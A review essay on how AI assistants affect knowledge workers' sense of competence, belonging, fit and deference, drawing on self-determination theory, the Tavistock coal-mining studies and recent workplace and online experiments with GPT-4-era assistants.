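# Working alongside AI in knowledge jobs: fit, belonging and deference

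## What fit, competence, belonging and deference mean at work

Knowledge work, such as analysis, design, law, medicine or programming, mainly produces information, judgment or text. Many knowledge workers now use AI assistants, which draft, summarise, calculate and write code on request. Psychologists, management scholars and computer scientists study how this affects workers as well as their output: whether people feel capable, whether they still feel part of a group, whether the tools suit them and whether they keep using their own judgment.

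Most US employees do not use AI at work every day, even in technology and finance. In August 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's running survey of US employees, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use was highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and no other industry exceeded 17%. These figures are by industry, not occupation, so they are only a rough guide to knowledge workers.

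An invented case helps to distinguish the main ideas. An analyst at an insurance company writes a monthly report on the cost of claims, and for the past year she has written it with an AI assistant. The reports are now clearer and come out two days earlier, and her manager has told her so. When a number looked odd, she used to ask a colleague in the claims department what had happened. Now she asks the assistant, and she and the colleague have not spoken since spring. She does not much like the assistant, because it is chatty and congratulatory and arranges arguments in an order that nobody in her office would use. At some point she stopped checking its figures against the claims database.

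Her performance has improved with AI and she probably feels more capable, but she has less contact with her colleagues. She dislikes the tool, which feels foreign to her, but still relies on it completely. Another worker could easily enjoy using the assistant and still check every number. Competence, belonging, felt fit and deference can each change without the others, so a researcher who measured only one would learn little about the rest.

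### Competence and belonging

Psychologists of motivation use "competence" to mean the feeling of being effective and capable at one's work, which differs from doing the work well. The idea is part of self-determination theory, which holds that people have three innate psychological needs. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, name them as competence, relatedness (feeling connected to others) and autonomy (acting of one's own will). They hold that a person deprived of any of the three will do badly, even one who claims not to value it, and that "one or two are not enough". If they are right, writing better reports cannot make up for the company the analyst has lost.

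Deci and Ryan also report that praise for competence makes people more willing to do a task for its own interest only when they feel responsible for having done it well. The experiments behind this finding date from the 1970s and 1980s and did not involve AI, but if the analyst thinks the assistant wrote the good parts, her manager's compliments may likewise do little for her. Frenzel-Piasentin, Finze and Kosok (2026), in *You Don't Have To Use What The AI Suggests*, found a similar problem in focus groups with knowledge workers. AI separated how well people performed from how much mastery they felt they had, which the study calls a problem of "competence authenticity". Focus groups can show that some workers recognise the experience, but not how many have it.

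Deci and Ryan complain that people confuse autonomy with independence, though a person can willingly rely on others. Autonomy also differs slightly from agency, the feeling that you control the work and that the result is yours. The analyst freely chose to hand over the arithmetic, so her autonomy may be intact even as the report feels less and less like hers.

It is still unclear whether AI helps meet these needs or undermines them. In *Why Gen AI Feels So Threatening to Workers*, an article for managers, Hermann, Puntoni and Morewedge (2026) argue that generative AI often threatens all three, and that workers whose needs go unmet may disengage or quietly oppose the technology. Focus group participants gave more mixed accounts, saying that AI helped them learn and made it easier to communicate with colleagues, but also that it caused friction and left them less connected.

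Belonging is the feeling of being accepted by and connected to the people one works with, and is close to what Deci and Ryan call relatedness. *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging* (Leary and Gabriel, 2022) traces the wider interest in belonging to a single article, *The Need to Belong* (Baumeister and Leary, 1995), which argued that people have a basic drive to keep up at least a minimum number of lasting, positive relationships. Satisfying the drive takes both frequent, pleasant contact with a few people and a stable bond in which each cares about the other's welfare. Contact with a changing series of strangers is not enough, nor is a bond without regular contact.

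The analyst's trips to the claims department were short and concerned numbers, but they were frequent and always to the same person, which is how such bonds usually form. Conversation with the assistant, however pleasant, does not meet the second condition unless one believes that the assistant and the analyst care about each other's welfare. Even so, she may not feel that she belongs less. Baumeister and Leary thought that one relationship could partly replace another and that the drive to form them weakens once a person has enough. An analyst with good friends at lunch might hardly notice losing touch with the claims colleague. Researchers who find that people ask colleagues for less therefore still have to ask separately whether they feel they belong.

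There is some reason to expect competence and belonging to rise together. Baumeister and Leary observed that people prefer achievements that others recognise and value to solitary ones, so being good at something is partly a way of being accepted. Their theory does not settle whether colleagues extend that recognition to work done with AI, which is an empirical question.

### Three kinds of fit

Two research traditions use "fit" to mean different things. Organisational psychologists study person-environment fit, the match between a person and their work environment. *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) pooled 172 studies and distinguished a person's fit with the job, the organisation, the work group and the supervisor. Someone can suit a job but not the people they work with. *Different Fits Satisfy Different Needs* connected this research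 with self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, and found that different kinds of fit met different needs, which in turn predicted different outcomes for employees.

Information systems researchers ask instead whether a technology suits a task. Goodhue and Thompson (1995), in *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance*, proposed that a technology improves a person's performance only if the person uses it and it fits the work it supports. Data from more than 600 people in two companies gave this proposal moderate support. Newcastle University's *Task Technology Fit*, a review of the theory, describes it as a merger of two earlier lines of research with little in common. Both conditions matter for AI, since employees may ignore an excellent assistant or all use one that doesn't suit their work.

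Neither tradition had AI assistants in mind, and for them it helps to separate fit to the task, to the person and to the group's way of working. Fit to the task is a question of whether the assistant can do what the claims report requires, and for the analyst it can. Fit to the person is what the term felt fit covers: a worker's sense that the makers designed a system for people like them and for the way they work. Some experimenters ask about it almost in those words, with a survey item on whether an assistant seems "made for people like me". The analyst would answer no. (A more ambitious notion, "person-AI fit", comes from Bieńkowska, Małecki and colleagues (2025), in *Person–AI Bidirectional Fit*, but rests on one hiring decision and a system of their own.)

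Fit to the group's way of working concerns how a team divides its work, passes it on and catches mistakes. It is the easiest kind to overlook because no single user can report it. The analyst's office found out that a number was wrong through her walks to the claims department, which had looked like a small inefficiency.

### The coal-mining studies

The idea that a method can suit the task but damage the group comes from a 1951 study of the "longwall" method in British coal mines, by Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, a guide to the study from the podcast Talking About Organizations, miners had previously dug coal by hand in small teams that did every task themselves and formed strong bonds. Mechanisation allowed mines to work one very long face, but it spread the men out along it and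 divided the job among three shifts, so no team saw the whole of it. The method was more efficient on paper, but morale fell, the shifts blamed one another, and managers who could no longer see the operation added layers of supervision.

The 1951 paper left out a successful case that Trist and Bamforth knew about. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that Bamforth had gone back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found miners on a new seam working in self-governing groups, with modern equipment, high output and little absence. The regional coal board feared that other miners would want the same arrangement, so it stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in print. Readers of the paper therefore learned about the damage but not the evidence that machinery need not cause it.

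Trist, Higgin and colleagues later provided that evidence in *Alternative Work Organizations*, which compared two longwall faces at neighbouring pits with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On one face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men worked as a single team, shared one pay packet equally and rotated among tasks and shifts as they chose.

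Men on the divided face missed 20.0% of possible shifts, against 8.2% on the shared one. The divided face produced 67% of its estimated potential and the shared face 95%, although part of the gap is due to poorer haulage, which the first figure does not allow for. About a quarter of working time on the divided face went on extra work that one group had made for another. Cutters, for instance, were paid by the yard and did not bother about coal they left for the next shift to dig out. Nobody had much reason to object, since the extra work was paid. An analyst who sends out unchecked figures similarly makes extra work for whoever has to use them next.

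The comparison covers only two faces, and the men were not assigned at random, since the shared team had organised itself. Pay differed along with teamwork, so we can't tell which had the larger effect. The comparison is still evidence against the belief that the machinery dictated the way of working, because the mines could choose how to organise the work with much the same equipment.

Sociotechnical theory came from these studies. It treats the people and equipment of a workplace as two parts of one system that have to be designed together. Trist first wrote of finding the best match between them. His colleague Fred Emery later called this "joint optimization" and argued that improving either part alone makes the whole work worse. Recent writing on AI also uses the principle. *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* applies it to human control over automated systems and traces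 it to the 1951 paper, though by Trist's account the phrase came out of Emery's work with Norwegian industry in the 1960s. An employer who chose the analyst's assistant for the quality of its reports, and never asked what her visits to the claims department were for, has considered only the equipment.

### Deference and automation bias

Deference means accepting a system's output in place of one's own judgment, whether or not the output is right. Overreliance means following the output when it is wrong. If the assistant gets four of the 200 figures in the claims report wrong and the analyst accepts them all, she defers on all 200 and overrelies on four, without knowing which four. Deference can be reasonable, because checking takes time and some tools rarely make mistakes. Few people rework a pocket calculator's sums, for example. Because accepting output can be reasonable, experimenters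 who measure reliance need cases in which they already know that the advice is bad.

Automation bias, a tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence, is one reason people defer. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots in automated cockpits. It produces two kinds of mistake. The analyst may act on the assistant's wrong total even though the correct one is in a database she can open. Or she may not notice that a region sent no data this month because the assistant didn't mention it. People can also defer without this bias, for example because of a deadline or because a manager has told everyone to trust the tool.

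This matters most when an employer relies on the worker for oversight, which means checking a system's output or actions and having the power to correct or stop them. If the insurance company regards the analyst as the check on its assistant, it believes it has oversight that it doesn't actually have.

Deference also limits what the pair can achieve. Researchers call it augmentation when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the two together also do better than the AI alone. The analyst's reports show augmentation, but there can be no synergy on the figures because she adds nothing to what the assistant gives her.

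### What each kind of study can show

Researchers could study the analyst's office in several ways, and each would teach them different things. In a field experiment, the company would give the assistant to some employees at random and compare them with the rest. This is the best way to learn whether the assistant caused a change in real work. It is less good at explaining the change, and the result comes from one company and one version of a tool that its maker may soon replace. Effects on relationships are especially hard to detect because they spill over to employees without the assistant. The colleague in claims, for example, loses his visitor even if he wasn't given the assistant himself.

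In a scenario experiment, also called a vignette study, researchers randomly vary a written description of a work situation and ask people how they would react. They can change a single detail, such as whether a co-worker used AI, and be fairly sure that it caused any difference in the reactions. But the co-worker is imaginary, and people do not always behave as they predict. In experiments on deference, researchers observe behaviour directly by planting errors in the advice and counting how many people follow them. The participants are often new to the task and have little to lose by getting it wrong.

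Surveys can show how common something is and what it correlates with, but they are weak evidence about causes, which their publishers sometimes overlook. Gallup calls manager support the strongest driver of widespread AI adoption because employees who strongly agree that their manager supports it are 1.7 times as likely to use AI frequently. Manager support may increase use, but keen users may also be quicker to see their managers as supportive, and managers may be more supportive where AI already works well. Diary studies, which question the same people day after day, can show whether a lonely day tends to follow a day of heavy AI use, but they cannot rule out that a looming deadline caused both.

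Researchers cannot use interviews and workplace observation to measure how many analysts have stopped checking their figures, but these methods are the most likely way to find out about the walks to the claims department, which nobody writing a questionnaire would have thought to ask about. Interviewers depend on what people notice and will admit to. An analyst who has gradually stopped checking may sincerely say that she still does it, but an observer at the next desk would see that she doesn't open the database.

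## Field experiments in companies: team results and mood

Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble each spent a working day in an online workshop. They developed ideas their own business units needed, such as new products, packaging or shop displays, and the best proposals would go to the heads of those units. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without an AI assistant. Each pair joined one person from research and development (R&D) with one from a commercial department, as the company does in early product work. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, or on GPT-4o at the July workshop, and the people assigned to use it had an hour's training beforehand.

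### One person with AI against two people

Experts scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced. The table compares each group with people who worked alone without AI. Differences are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A difference of 0.37 standard deviations means a score about 10% higher.

| | Quality of proposal | Change in positive emotions | Change in negative emotions |
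|---|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 (may be chance) |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 (less certain) |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it, which could be due to chance, and on average they scored about the same as individuals with AI. Having a colleague may still have helped produce the very best proposals. About 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8% of those from individuals with AI, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These results are evidence of augmentation, but the researchers could not test for synergy because they had no proposals written by AI alone.

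AI also narrowed the gap between departments. When people worked alone without it, R&D staff proposed mostly technical ideas and commercial staff mostly commercial ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were spread similarly across the range from commercial to technical, and quality did not suffer. Pairs changed too, but less. Their proposals without AI tended to cluster towards one end or the other, probably because one partner's view had prevailed, and with AI they formed a single cluster. The statistic used to measure this clustering fell from 0.564 to 0.482. By convention, a value above about 0.555 suggests two clusters, so the pairs without AI were only just above the threshold.

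Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe this as bridging the silos between functions, which is true of the proposals. But an R&D specialist who gets commercial advice from an assistant can write a balanced proposal without meeting anyone from the commercial side, much as the insurance analyst stopped visiting the claims department. The departments could come to know each other less well even as their proposals become more balanced.

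People without AI were better at choosing among their own ideas. Everyone wrote down five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% of the time for the groups with AI. The researchers suspect this is because an assistant tends to agree where a colleague would object, but they did not test it. The AI users still ended up with better proposals because their ideas were better to begin with.

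AI users were also 9 percentage points less likely to expect to rank in the top tenth, even though their work was better. People's guesses about their rank are a crude measure of how competent they feel, but the result is consistent with the gap between performance and mastery that knowledge workers described in the focus groups.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) compared an AI partner with a human one more directly, though not inside a company. In October 2024 they recruited 2,234 people in the US through a website for paid research participants and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person shared a workspace and a chat window with either another participant or an AI agent. The agent, built on GPT-4o, could write text, choose or generate pictures and send messages unprompted.

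In the October 2026 revision of the paper, people with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads per person than people with a human partner. A pair of people still made more ads in total than one person with an AI. Nobody worked without a partner, so the 50% could reflect how much the AI helped or how much time strangers lose coordinating with each other.

Independent raters preferred the text in ads made by people working with AI and the pictures in ads made by people alone. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, both kinds had similar click rates. The ads made with AI were more alike, as were the AI-assisted proposals at Procter & Gamble. A manager who judges each piece separately would not notice that loss of variety.

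### What the mood results show

Before and after the task, participants in the Procter & Gamble experiment rated how enthusiastic, energetic, excited, anxious, frustrated and distressed they felt. Positive feelings rose more with AI than without it, and rose most in pairs with AI. Negative feelings fell among individuals with AI. They seemed to fall among pairs with AI too, but that result disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences such as seniority and earlier AI use.

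Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can fill part of the "social and motivational role" of human teammates. Their evidence supports only the motivational part. None of the six feelings refers to another person, and an absorbing puzzle could raise enthusiasm just as well. People can enjoy their work while losing any sense of belonging among colleagues. The researchers don't report whether participants felt accepted by their partners or spoke to them again the following week. Most partners hardly knew each other, so most pairs had little relationship for the assistant to strengthen or weaken.

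I also matters what the groups without AI were missing.

People had signed up for the workshop as part of a generative AI training programme. Some got a lesson and an AI assistant, while others spent the day on a familiar exercise. The researchers did not tell anyone about the different groups, and they first measured mood after assigning people to them, which should account for any initial disappointment. This measurement would not account for boredom that set in later or for the pleasure of a new tool. But novelty can't be the whole explanation, since most participants already had access to ChatGPT at work.

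Ju and Aral recorded every message but did not measure mood. People sent an AI partner 56% more messages than they sent a human one, and a larger share of those messages concerned the task. The share of social and emotional messages was 23% higher in human pairs. In one human pair, a participant apologised for going to get coffee and the partner replied that there was no hurry.

Social and emotional messages made up a smaller share of what people sent to an AI partner, but people sent it far more messages overall. Multiplying the averages suggests that they sent an AI partner at least as many social and emotional messages as they sent a human one, so the smaller share may not reflect coldness towards machines. Few can have mistaken the AI for a person, since about 95% of those with an AI partner suspected that it was an AI, even though the researchers did not reveal who was who until the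 end.

People who sent a larger share of personal messages produced more ads when paired with another person, but fewer and worse ads when paired with an AI. The chat may not have caused this difference, because people who are used to AI may both chat less and work better. Still, one would expect this pattern if small talk helps people coordinate with each other but not with an AI.

### A script for working together

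An employer who worries about colleagues drifting apart could require them to use AI together. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tried this with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., in 194 pairs. Everyone had Copilot, an AI assistant made by Microsoft, where all the researchers work. Half the pairs had to meet online, talk through a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the business, and then have Copilot draft the plan from the transcript. The other pairs could use Copilot as they liked, and both groups had 30 minutes.

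The pairs without a script did much better, with plans that scored 15.63 out of 22 on average, compared with 10.68 for the scripted pairs. Of the 97 pairs in each group, 93 without a script produced a plan, compared with 71 with one. Most scripted pairs did not manage to follow the script. Among the 62 that produced a plan and reported how they had worked, 22 met and used Copilot together, 17 met but used it separately, and 23 could not meet.

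All the unscripted pairs worked in the morning and all the scripted pairs in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that an afternoon slump could explain the whole gap only if it were nearly three times as strong as the largest in the research literature. They concede that the afternoon may have differed in other ways, such as a slower network or more tired organisers.

The pairs that could not meet scored 12.3, almost the same as the 12.5 of the pairs that followed the script, while unscripted pairs with comparable data scored 17.2. If drafting jointly with AI were the main problem, the pairs that never did it should have scored higher. Time lost trying to connect, or something else about the afternoon, is a better explanation for their low scores, although the researchers did not assign pairs to these subgroups at random.

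The grading probably exaggerated the gap as well. An AI model graded the plans and tended to give longer ones higher scores. The unscripted pairs' plans averaged 740 words, compared with 454 for the scripted pairs. Adjusting for length reduces the difference from about 5 points to 3.3.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence against using AI jointly, but better evidence that a sensible-looking routine can fail for practical reasons. Farach and colleagues cite the 1951 coal-mining paper to support giving people a structure, but in the later comparison of two coal faces, the more successful team had organised itself.

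The scripted pairs rated their productivity, smooth collaboration, confidence and motivation at an average of 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.38 for the unscripted pairs, a difference that may be due to chance. A manager who relied on such a survey would not have learned that more than a quarter of the scripted pairs had failed to produce a plan. The researchers designed the script partly to preserve the connection between colleagues, but they report no measure of whether it did.

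In a second task, the same employees worked alone. Those from the scripted pairs now had training that encouraged them to treat AI as a "thought partner", much like a smart intern they could brief and question. The others had ordinary training in Copilot's features. The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the ordinary group 17.3, a difference that may again be due to chance.

More of the thought-partner group's documents got full marks (77% against 62%), but the researchers chose that comparison only after finding that two-thirds of all the documents had the maximum score. Also, 55% of the thought-partner group produced no document, against 37% of the others, so the difference could be due to more capable employees staying to the end rather than to the training. The group's enthusiasm for experimenting with AI also rose, but this was probably a recovery, because its attitudes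 to AI had been lower after the frustrating first task.

### Contact with colleagues over several months

Longer experiments can follow contact between colleagues in their normal jobs. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month trial that randomly assigned access to Copilot among 7,137 workers at 66 firms. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a first report on the trial, workers with access spent 12 minutes less a week reading email, and those who used the tool at least weekly saved half an hour. Meetings changed little, apart from a 5% rise in the number of recurring ones. The email figures do not show whether workers stopped reading newsletters or notes from friends in other departments.

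The trial was also poorly suited to detecting effects on teams. The researchers separately analyzed workers whose close colleagues had the most access to Copilot, but on average only 37% of those colleagues had it.

Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment, reported in *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some got an assistant adapted to the firm's own knowledge and the rest worked as usual. After three months, those with the assistant had become more central in the firm's networks, meaning they collaborated and shared knowledge with more colleagues than the control group did. A secondary account, HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, reports an average gain of 7.8 collaboration ties, against 1.1 in the control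 group, and identifies the models as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

So an assistant does not have to replace colleagues the way it did for the insurance analyst. It is less clear why these employees gained contacts. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, an earlier version of the study, proposed that AI acts as a translator, making collaboration easier. The revised version proposes that AI frees up time for collaboration. Both versions also propose that AI makes its users more worth consulting, and technical support staff did gain more than sales staff as sources and recipients of knowledge.

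The way a firm introduces AI may also bring people together. In the Copilot trial, attendance at large meetings rose mainly in the first month, and the researchers suspect these were training sessions. At the technology firm, according to HCL Review, the assistant came with training and encouragement from managers. That support could have led to some of the new ties.

More ties also don't necessarily mean more belonging. A support specialist who now answers questions from eight more people has more contact, but she may not be closer to any of them and may mainly have more interruptions. The network experiment is still the best evidence here on whether AI reduces contact at work, and it suggests that AI increases it.

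### What a day leaves out

In both the Procter & Gamble experiment and Ju and Aral's, people working with AI on short, well-defined tasks could match or exceed what people achieved with a human partner. Neither experiment could show what happens when people turn to AI instead of colleagues every day. Doing so saves time immediately but causes problems later, when an employee needs a favour or a warning from someone she no longer knows well. These problems could not appear between partners who met for a day, with no shared past and usually no future together.

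The one-day workshop also could not capture most of what happens to work after someone submits it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that it did not include long-running coordination or repeated rework. A proposal that impresses an expert reader may still cause trouble for the engineers who have to build it. The researchers add that some friction between colleagues is useful for creative work, so the calm of working with an AI assistant might lead to weaker ideas over a year.

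Short trials can also understate benefits. Most of the Procter & Gamble participants had little practice in instructing an AI assistant. The Gap pairs tried their script once, and they might have done much better with a reliable connection and a few more attempts.

The Procter & Gamble, advertising and network experiments all used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Current models are far more capable, so the gains in quality would probably be larger now, and the weakness with pictures may be gone. The effect on contact between colleagues is harder to predict, because a better assistant leaves people with more free time but fewer reasons to ask each other questions.

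Researchers have begun to design trials around these gaps. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, a trial registered by researchers at Georgetown and Oxford, again has people work alone or in teams, with or without AI. This time the researchers will examine what participants learn and how they collaborate with peers and supervisors. The trial runs until February 2027.

Castro (2026), in *Generative AI and the Social Fabric of Organizations*, registered a longer trial at a bank in Uganda, due to run from September 2026 to the end of 2027. Loan officers in 40 branches will get an AI assistant, and 40 similar branches will serve as controls. The main outcome is how much support and knowledge employees exchange with peers and supervisors. Because the bank is introducing the tool branch by branch, most of an officer's close colleagues will have it if she does, unlike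 in the Copilot trial.

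## Experiments on whether an assistant feels made for its user

The company experiments mostly compared people who had an AI assistant with people who did not, so they could not show whether a different design would have suited users better. To find that out, researchers have to give people the same task with different versions of an assistant and ask how well the assistant fitted them.

### Asking for a promotion

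In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication*, Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2023) had people write an imaginary email asking their manager for a promotion. They recruited US adults through a website for paid research participants and had usable data from 738. One group wrote unaided. The other two had a GPT-4-based assistant that suggested up to 20 words to continue the text whenever the writer paused. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word or ignore it.

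Kadoma and colleagues told the model to sound self-assured for one group and hesitant for the other. A typical self-assured suggestion was "It is fair to align my compensation with these mounting responsibilities." A hesitant one was "I certainly don't want to come across as ungrateful or discontented." Earlier research describes assertive talk as typical of men in Western workplaces, so the researchers expected the hesitant assistant to suit women and non-binary people better than men.

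Afterwards, everyone with an assistant rated two statements, that it "was made for people like me" and that it "sounded like I would write myself". The researchers call this sense of fit "inclusion". Participants also answered two questions about how much control they had felt over the writing process and the final version, and two about ownership, covering how far the message was theirs and how much it sounded like them. All the answers were on five-point scales.

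The researchers also measured reliance as the share of characters in the finished email that the assistant wrote, from 0 (the person wrote everything) to 1 (the assistant wrote everything). The measure counts only accepted text, so someone who read a suggestion and rewrote it in their own words would score 0.

The first two rows of the table show how many people agreed or strongly agreed, and the other rows show how many answered "a lot" or "a great deal".

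| | Hesitant: men | Hesitant: women and non-binary people | Self-assured: men | Self-assured: women and non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant was made for people like me | 65.1% | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| Assistant sounded like I would write | 42.8% | 45.7% | 50.0% | 51.8% |
| Control over the process | 61.1% | 61.2% | 48.0% | 49.0% |
| Control over the final version | 73.0% | 80.2% | 59.6% | 70.7% |
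| The message is mine | 55.6% | 53.5% | 41.4% | 44.1% |

About two-thirds of people thought the assistant was made for people like them, but only about half thought it wrote like them, so they evidently took the first statement to cover more than style. That statement is vague, since "people like me" could mean women, office workers or anyone who finds it awkward to ask for money, and users can only guess whom the makers had in mind.

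The assistant's style had little or no effect on felt fit. The original paper reports no significant effect on either statement. Kadoma's dissertation, *Beyond Fairness Metrics* (2026), reports a small effect on the first statement in the same data. People with the self-assured assistant rated it about 0.2 points higher (p = 0.018). The researchers tested six questions, so one result of this strength could well be chance. Another passage in the dissertation reports no effect on inclusion. The style also did not affect men differently from women and non-binary people, though the researchers had expected it to.

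The hesitant assistant made people feel more in control and more likely to feel that the message was theirs. Resemblance to their own writing doesn't explain this, because the self-assured assistant was closer to how people wrote unaided. Three annotators rated the assertiveness of every email from 1 to 10, and unaided emails averaged 6.2, compared with 6.5 for those written with the self-assured assistant and 5.2 for those written with the hesitant one.

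A likelier explanation is that a hesitant assistant is not much help in asking for a promotion. The AI wrote 45% of the average email in the hesitant group and 55% in the self-assured group. People with the less useful assistant wrote more of the email themselves, and may have been right to feel that it was more their own.

The researchers asked only the people who had an assistant about control and ownership, so the experiment can't show how much ownership either group lost compared with writing alone.

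### Felt fit and the sense of agency

Kadoma and colleagues then ran an exploratory analysis, meaning one they had not planned in advance. They averaged the four answers on control and ownership into a single score for agency, and the two on inclusion into a score for felt fit. For women and non-binary people, leaving out the terms for age, race, income and the assistant's style, their statistical model comes to:

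agency = 3.66 − 3.45 × reliance + 0.14 × fit + 0.67 × reliance × fit

Reliance runs from 0 to 1 and fit from 1 to 5. Because of the last term, the effect of reliance on predicted agency depends on how well the assistant seems to fit. Moving from an email with no AI text to one written entirely by AI lowers the predicted agency score by 2.8 points for someone who gave the assistant the lowest fit rating, but by only 0.1 for someone who gave it the highest.

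Felt fit was also more closely linked to agency among women and non-binary people than among men. When the AI had written half the email, each extra point of fit went with about 0.47 more points of agency for women and non-binary people and about 0.27 more for men. The researchers did not test whether fit reduced the loss of agency from heavy reliance more for one gender than for another.

Kadoma and colleagues measured how well people felt the assistant fit them but did not assign that fit, so their study can't show that a better-fitting assistant would let people hand over more work without feeling that they had lost control of it. They come close to claiming this when they write that inclusion "mitigated" the loss of agency. But they asked about fit after the task, in the same questionnaire as agency, and people who had felt in control may have decided for that reason that the assistant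 suited them. People who were pleased with their email may also have given everything higher marks.

Some of the pattern may also come from overlap between the questions. One fit question was whether the assistant sounded like the writer, and one agency question was whether the message did. These are almost the same question when the AI wrote the whole email, but they are unrelated when it wrote none of it. Fit and agency scores would therefore be more closely related as reliance on the AI rose, even if fit had no effect on how much control people felt they had.

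The researchers randomly assigned only the assistant's style, and the results don't support the causal reading. The self-assured style raised felt fit slightly, if at all, and lowered control and ownership. These results don't refute the causal reading either, because the style also changed how much text people accepted. A proper test would give some people an assistant adapted to their own past emails and others one adapted to a stranger's.

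### Copying, collaborating and writing alone

Reliance was more strongly linked to agency than felt fit was, but people in the promotion experiment chose how much to rely on the assistant themselves. Yidan Yin, a management scholar at Penn State, and her colleagues instead assigned people to different ways of using AI in a study in *Scientific Reports*. According to the Penn State press release *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, they recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management and gave them writing tasks like those in their jobs.

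For the first task, one group wrote unaided, another used AI to work on their own ideas, and a third had to copy and paste what the AI produced. Everyone did a second task unaided. After each task, participants rated how meaningful the work was, how much the result felt like their own, and how confident they were that they could do such a task without AI. Psychologists call this confidence self-efficacy, and it is close to competence as this literature uses the term.

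After the first task, people who had copied and pasted felt nearly 20% less ownership than those who had written unaided. Their confidence and sense of meaning were each nearly 10% lower. People who had collaborated with AI did not differ meaningfully from the unaided writers, but each group had roughly 90 people, so the study could have missed a small loss.

The people who had copied also enjoyed the first task more and were happier with the result, with gains of up to 29%, even though they felt less capable. This is another reason not to treat the good mood at Procter & Gamble as evidence that people there felt competent.

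When everyone wrote unaided, the extra satisfaction disappeared. People who had copied the first time were now 21% less satisfied with their work than those who had written unaided both times, and their confidence and sense of meaning were still lower. Those who had collaborated with AI did not have the same drop in satisfaction.

Penn State concludes that returning to unaided work does not easily undo the damage. However, the whole experiment lasted 20 to 30 minutes, so the effects only had to last until the end of the next task. Some of the dissatisfaction may come from people correctly seeing that their own writing is rougher than the polished AI text they had just submitted. They may not have lost any skill or confidence they would need the following week.

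The participants also had no choice about copying. Deci and Ryan's theory would predict that people mind handing over their work more when someone makes them do it. An employee who decides to paste in a routine notice to get on with something harder might not feel any loss.

Two other experiments found that work done with AI felt less meaningful. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted and manual work among 408 people and found that AI reduced both meaning and ownership, but less so for people satisfied with their jobs. In Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, researchers asked 3,628 people in the US and the Netherlands to help with a slogan encouraging people to drink more water. Labelling a slogan as AI-made slightly lowered how meaningful people found the task and lowered their effort more. The label had these effects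 even though no one had to copy and paste, so some of the loss may come from knowing that a machine did the interesting part.

### Matching the assistant to the user

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) examined ways to protect writers' sense of ownership when they use AI. Adapting the assistant to the user's style restored part of the lost sense of ownership, raising ratings by about 0.43, but coaching from an AI persona did not prevent the loss. This is better evidence that fit matters than the correlation in the promotion experiment, because the researchers changed the assistant's fit directly.

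Matching the user's style also increased the share of AI text that people used by 5 percentage points and made them feel more strongly that the text was theirs. Writers may find this pleasant, but it is not obviously good for employers who want them to notice when the assistant is wrong.

Kadoma points out other drawbacks of personalisation in her dissertation. To learn someone's style, an assistant has to collect a lot of their writing. It may also guess the user's identity and respond with a stereotype, so people must choose between a generic assistant and one that makes assumptions about them. She cites research in which women worried more than men about both problems.

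An assistant and its user might share personality traits as well as a style. Ju and Aral (2025) studied this in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, using the 1,258 people who had worked with an AI partner in their advertising experiment. Each person had first filled in a short questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers had randomly instructed each AI agent to behave as though it were high or low on each trait. This gave 25 combinations of a human trait with an AI trait.

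Advertisements were worse for some combinations of user and agent personality. The largest effect, 0.39 standard deviations, was for extraverted people working with a conscientious agent. Conscientious people did worse with an agreeable agent (0.29), and neurotic people did worse with a conscientious one (0.26). These figures compare people at the two ends of a trait, so the difference would be smaller for most users.

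No simple rule determined which agent suited which person. Extraverted people wrote better text with an extraverted agent and conscientious people with a conscientious one, but open people also wrote better text with a conscientious agent, so similarity alone doesn't explain the results. Ju and Aral accept that nobody could have fully predicted which pairings would work well or badly, and they expect the details to change with the model.

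In the three worst pairings, the agents objected to their partners' ideas slightly less and took instructions slightly more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspected something similar at Procter & Gamble, where people using AI were worse at picking their own best idea. If this explains the poor results, the problem with a badly matched assistant may be that it is too agreeable.

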